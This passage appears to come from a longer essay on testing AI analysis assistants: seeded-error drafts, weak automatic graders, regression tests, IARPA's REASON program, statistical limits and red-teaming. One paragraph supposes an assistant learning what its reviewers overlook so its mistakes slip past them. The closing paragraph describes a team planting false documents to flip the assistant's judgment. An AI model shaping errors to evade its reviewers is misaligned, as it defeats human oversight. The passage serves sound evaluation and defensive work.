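The test must also include correct drafts. Suppose that before the feedback, analysts flag 14 of 20 drafts seeded with errors and 6 of 60 clean ones. If they flag 8 of the seeded drafts and 6 of the clean ones afterward, they have become worse at noticing errors. If they flag 18 of the seeded drafts but also 30 of the clean ones, they may only have become more suspicious.

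Seeded errors are a weak test of the assistant's persuasiveness because a tester wrote them. An assistant that has learned what its reviewers overlook will make different mistakes, probably subtler ones. The agency therefore needs to count seeded errors to check whether reviewers are alert, and the assistant's own errors to check whether it has learned to get mistakes past them. The agency also needs a list of every seeded draft and a lock that prevents anyone from sending one to a policymaker.

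Having software look for the errors would be much cheaper, but that software needs the same test. *DREAM* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers added circular arguments and unsupported claims to reports while keeping the prose fluent. One existing automatic grader, DRB–RACE, lowered its scores by only about 9 percent on average, and often scored a flawed report above a sound one. The paper's own grader did much better, lowering its scores by about 40 percent, though its developers also designed the test.

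An earlier experiment was more discouraging. *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers* (2025) planted faulty logic in scientific papers and found no statistically significant effect on any tested system's reviews. The paper suggests that better results elsewhere came from errors a model can spot from memory, such as a wrong version of a well-known formula. Newer models may reason better, but an agency that tests its checking software only with wrong dates and misquoted reports could easily conclude that the software works, even if it would miss a reversed link.

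### Rerunning old cases

Every correction can break something that used to work. Programmers check for this with regression testing, which means keeping a collection of old cases and running all of them after each change. An agency can do the same whenever an analyst adds or edits an analysis rule.

Each stored case needs the question, the evidence available at the time, and the result the assistant should reach. For the exception about flatcars in summer, the collection should include a June when the railway was only storing them, a June when the army used them to move tanks, and a January when the exception should not apply. After the change, the software lists every step whose result changed. The analyst who made the change explains the differences she intended, and someone else investigates the rest.

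The comparison has to cover the steps as well as the conclusion, because taking minimums and maximums can hide a damaged rating until another item weakens, as the Varenian network showed.

The expected result should come from the outcome or from facts that people have checked. If the agency stores whatever the assistant concluded last year, the test will count last year's mistakes as correct and a good correction as a failure. Some old cases will need new expected results when circumstances change, for instance if the railway moves its summer storage.

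Language models are harder to test because their answers vary from run to run, so the agency has to run each case several times and compare the averages. If it has 200 cases and flags any change large enough that chance would produce it only 5 percent of the time, it will flag about ten cases even when nothing has changed. It can rerun the flagged cases before anybody investigates.

A model can also damage one part of a draft while fixing another. *Beyond Single-shot Writing* (2026) tested how five report-writing systems revise in response to comments on content, comments on format, and an instruction to reflect on their own work. It calls such systems unreliable at revising a report over several rounds. So when a model revises its draft after feedback about the flatcars, the agency should also check the paragraph on the summer exercise.

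Passing these tests shows only that the assistant still handles familiar cases. Developers see the cases repeatedly and adjust the rules until the assistant passes, so a perfect result doesn't show that it is accurate on new questions.

### IARPA's REASON program

IARPA, which also ran the CREATE program, has planned a more elaborate test than any of these for its Rapid Explanation, Analysis and Sourcing Online program (REASON). The program aims to build software with a narrower task, commenting on an analyst's draft while the analyst does the writing. The program's official page, *REASON*, compares the software to an automated grammar checker for evidence and reasoning.

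In DefenseScoop's *IARPA to develop novel AI that automatically generates tips*, the program manager, Steven Rieber, gave the example of an analyst who presses a button, learns of a report that contradicts her claim, and lowers her confidence. Rieber had taught analysts structured techniques and found that they seldom had time to use them, so he wanted a tool that needed little extra effort. He also argued that fully automated reports would have to be "just about perfect" and were a long way off. About three years later, the CIA announced its machine-generated report, though nobody has shown that it met his standard.

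SAM Daily's copy of the official notice, *Broad Agency Announcement (BAA) for Rapid Explanation, Analysis and Sourcing Online (REASON) Program* (2023), divides the work into three tasks. The software must find additional evidence for and against the draft's judgments, identify strengths and weaknesses in the draft's reasoning, and turn these findings into useful comments.

An independent team would test the systems on challenge problems, which IARPA described in answers to bidders in April 2023. Each round would have about 25 problems per task, on political, military, economic and other subjects. For the evidence task, a system would receive a draft and return up to eight further items of evidence, ranked by importance. It would draw them from a collection with at least 25 years of output from at least 20 major news outlets.

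The evidence score is a form of discounted cumulative gain, a standard measure for search engines. The usual formula divides an item's relevance by log₂(position + 1), so an item with a relevance of 3 adds 3 points in first place and about 0.95 in eighth. IARPA left the exact version to a later plan, but said that it would discount items that repeat one another. The testers then compare the system's total with that of an ideal list, which they compile from their own search and the competing systems' results. A system therefore loses no points for missing evidence that neither the testers nor any competing system found.

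For the reasoning task, the systems must separate real strengths from apparent ones. When IARPA was asked what this meant, one example it gave was the difference between being persuasive and being well-reasoned. This is the right distinction to test, but IARPA didn't explain in its published answers how the raters would make it.

Each phase ends with a "Final Exam" in which people working alone write reports with the software's help. Raters score the reports on six of the official standards: sourcing, uncertainty, assumptions, alternatives, logic and accuracy. IARPA's *Methods for Evaluating Analytic Quality of Reasoning RFI* (2021) had already asked outside experts how to measure whether reports cover the key evidence, evaluate it properly and draw accurate inferences, so the agency evidently considered the measurement problem unsolved.

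Accounts of the schedule differ. Cooper (2023) reported three phases with about 20 problems per round. Rieber described two phases of 24 and 18 months, which fits the "nearly four years" given in IARPA's *Using REASON to Improve Intel Analysis* (2023). IARPA also mentioned only a first and second phase in its answers to bidders. Two phases and about 25 problems therefore look more likely, at least after the notice was amended in April 2023.

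No results from REASON appear to be public. An August 2026 copy of the official page lists the call for proposals as closed and names no research teams. If work began soon after proposals were due in May 2023, the program's 42 months would end in about November 2026, so it could still be under way. IARPA says it generally measures progress every six to twelve months and ends approaches that miss their targets, but it has not announced whether it has done so for REASON.

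Even excellent results from REASON would answer only part of the question about feedback. IARPA told bidders not to expect enough contact with any one user for a system to learn from that person, so the program was not designed to test whether corrections make an assistant better. Higher report scores also wouldn't show whether the reports are right more often, which the official standards leave open too.

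### What no test can settle

A small agency may have only a few dozen forecasts a year with clear outcomes. If the difference between two versions' Brier scores varies from question to question with a standard deviation of 0.25, the average difference over 25 questions has a standard error of 0.05, too large to reliably distinguish an improvement of 0.03 from chance. With 400 questions, the standard error falls to about 0.013 if the questions are independent. Forty forecasts about the same brigade are not independent, because a single misunderstanding could distort them all.

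An agency can get more outcomes to check forecasts against by asking short-term questions, such as whether the defense minister will visit the border by Friday. It should not assume that an assistant with a good record on ministers' travel can also forecast wars.

Secrecy limits who can check the results. REASON's developers were to work only with unclassified material, while the testers would retrain the systems on classified documents and return only a summary, even to developers with security clearances. This protects the documents, but a developer who learns that a system did poorly on secret reports may not be able to find out why. An agency that tests only on newspaper articles avoids this problem but learns little about how the assistant handles a recruited source with a motive to lie.

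People also behave differently in a test. A judge who knows that some drafts contain planted errors will probably read more carefully than a reviewer with fifty drafts to clear by evening. Mixing a few drafts with planted errors into the normal day's work gives a more realistic estimate of how many errors reviewers catch, although the reviewers should know in general terms that the office does this.

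An adversary is harder to imitate because it will exploit the error that does the most damage. If Varenia learned that the assistant ignores empty flatcars in summer, it could move its tanks in June, and the assistant could miss the move despite years of good forecasts. The agency can ask a separate team to play Varenia, with only the access a foreign service might plausibly have, and count how many false documents the team must plant to change the assistant's judgment from "likely" to "unlikely". If one newspaper article is enough, the assistant is not ready for questions on which somebody wants to deceive it, however well it scores on other questions.
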